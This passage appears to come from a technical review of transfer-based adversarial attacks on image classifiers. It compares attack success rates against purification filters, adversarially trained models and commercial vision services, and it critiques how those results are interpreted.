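How attacks rank on undefended models can be a poor guide to how they rank after a filter is applied. The next table shows results, in percent, for four attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested. NRP and DiffPure are filters that clean the image before it reaches the classifier. The first row gives the models' error rates on unperturbed images.

| Attack | Undefended DenseNet-121 | NRP | DiffPure | Adversarially trained |
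|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 22.2 |
| PGD | 79.6 | 78.9 | 13.1 | 22.1 |
| DIM | 99.0 | 81.4 | 16.1 | 22.9 |
| RFA | 77.7 | 21.0 | 69.4 | 62.0 |
| CDA | 99.2 | 3.9 | 62.0 | 26.0 |

PGD's success rate is 75 points higher than CDA's after NRP but 49 points lower after DiffPure. Zhao and colleagues explain this by the texture of the perturbations. NRP learned to remove fairly smooth perturbations like CDA's and is less effective against fine, structured ones. DiffPure cleans images using Gaussian noise, which may not remove CDA's broader patterns. A single filter can therefore be a misleading test of whether a perturbation is fragile.

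PGD's 22.1% success rate on the adversarially trained model (last column) is no higher than that model's ordinary error rate (first row), so it is not evidence that the attack worked. Only RFA clearly works on this model, but its source model was also adversarially trained, so the choice of source model may explain the result as much as the perturbation pattern does.

Mistakes in the clean error rate can be just as misleading. Zhao and colleagues reported a clean accuracy for another defended model of 43.2% in the 2022 version and 77.0% in the 2023 version, but the attack results stayed the same. PGD's 61.2% success rate on that model is about 4 points above the clean error rate in the first version and 38 points above it in the second.

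In the same study, PGD still succeeded at least 98% of the time when a simple filter reduced the images' colour depth, randomly changed pixels, or randomly resized and padded the images. But the classifiers behind these filters were ResNets, like the source model, and PGD succeeded more often on them than on the unfiltered DenseNet-121. The tests were therefore close to white-box tests with a filter added, and they don't show how much a filter would protect an unfamiliar model.

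Wang and colleagues' results include similar reversals, so the better choice of attack depends on whether the target is defended. DIM beats TIM, which smooths the gradient, by 71.0% to 57.9% on an undefended VGG-16. After DiffPure, TIM leads by 32.3% to 19.9%, as one might expect if coarser patterns survive cleaning better. Among targeted attacks, L2T has the highest average success rate but succeeds only 0.2% of the time on an adversarially trained model and 2.9% after DiffPure. OPS averages 37.7%, well below L2T, but reaches 45.2% and 39.1% against those two defences.

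### Commercial image services

Laboratory targets usually have the same training data and labels as the source model. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested whether laboratory findings hold for commercial services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, whose training data and labels differ from the source model's. They applied 180 combinations of source model, training method and attack to 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial images for object recognition. They made another 36,000 for classifying faces by gender, which they tested on all the services except Google's.

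These services return several labels, each with a confidence score. A photograph of a baseball might come back as "sports", "sphere" and "baseball". For each of ten kinds of object, Mao and colleagues manually listed which of a service's labels fitted. They counted an image as misclassified if no fitting label passed a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba. With ResNet sources, the average misclassification rates were 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba. Mao and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank the services, because the rates depend on the chosen objects and label lists.

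Some laboratory findings held, while others did not:

| Laboratory finding | Result on commercial services |
|---|---|
| FGSM transfers better than PGD, and PGD better than C&W | Held for untargeted object recognition |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held in part: services returned the source model's wrong label for about 3% to 10% of images |
| Simpler source networks work better | Failed: ResNet depth made no clear difference for objects, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs |
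| VGG networks are the best sources | Failed: no type of network was consistently best |
| A higher $\ell_\infty$ limit improves transfer | Held in part: $\ell_2$ length was much more closely related to success |
| A larger gap between the top two raw scores improves transfer | Failed in many cases: the gap between probabilities was a better guide |

The targeted result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers count a match even when the service returns the correct label along with the wrong one. The choice of source model also affected the two kinds of success differently. For objects, pretraining the source model on all of ImageNet lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 percentage points but raised the matching rate by about the same amount.

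The finding about length matters most for comparing designs. The correlation between $\ell_2$ length and misclassification was above 0.8, while the correlation for the largest pixel change was at most 0.41. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so its advantage over PGD may come mostly from the greater length of its perturbations. Mao and colleagues also suggest that attacks transfer less well when they use too much information about the source model, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

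They also tried perturbations of maximum length that didn't use gradients. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 (about 25 steps) at random, trying up to 1,000 patterns per image until one fooled the source model. These images fooled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. For FGSM on a ResNet without pretraining, the paper's regression gives rates of about 31%, 27%, 14% and 15%. The comparison is rough, because the FGSM figures are estimates from a model of all the results and the random patterns had up to 1,000 chances to fool the source model, but it suggests that much of the success at this budget came from the amount of change. Random noise of the same $\ell_2$ length would be a useful control in any test of a new design, and few of the comparisons described so far include one.

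Zhao and colleagues ran a newer test on Google's service. With a budget of 16/255, PGD succeeded on 55% of images, MIM on 61%, DIM on 65%, IAA on 79% and CDA on 86%. The best attack, GAPF, reached 94%. Like CDA, it trains a generative network, but it targets the source's internal features. DIM, IAA and CDA had all scored around 99% on the DenseNet-121, an easier target, so the real differences between them didn't show there. The ranking still doesn't separate the effect of a perturbation's pattern from that of its size, because CDA's typical change in the 2022 measurements was 15.7 steps and GAPF's about 13.7, compared with DIM's 10.2.
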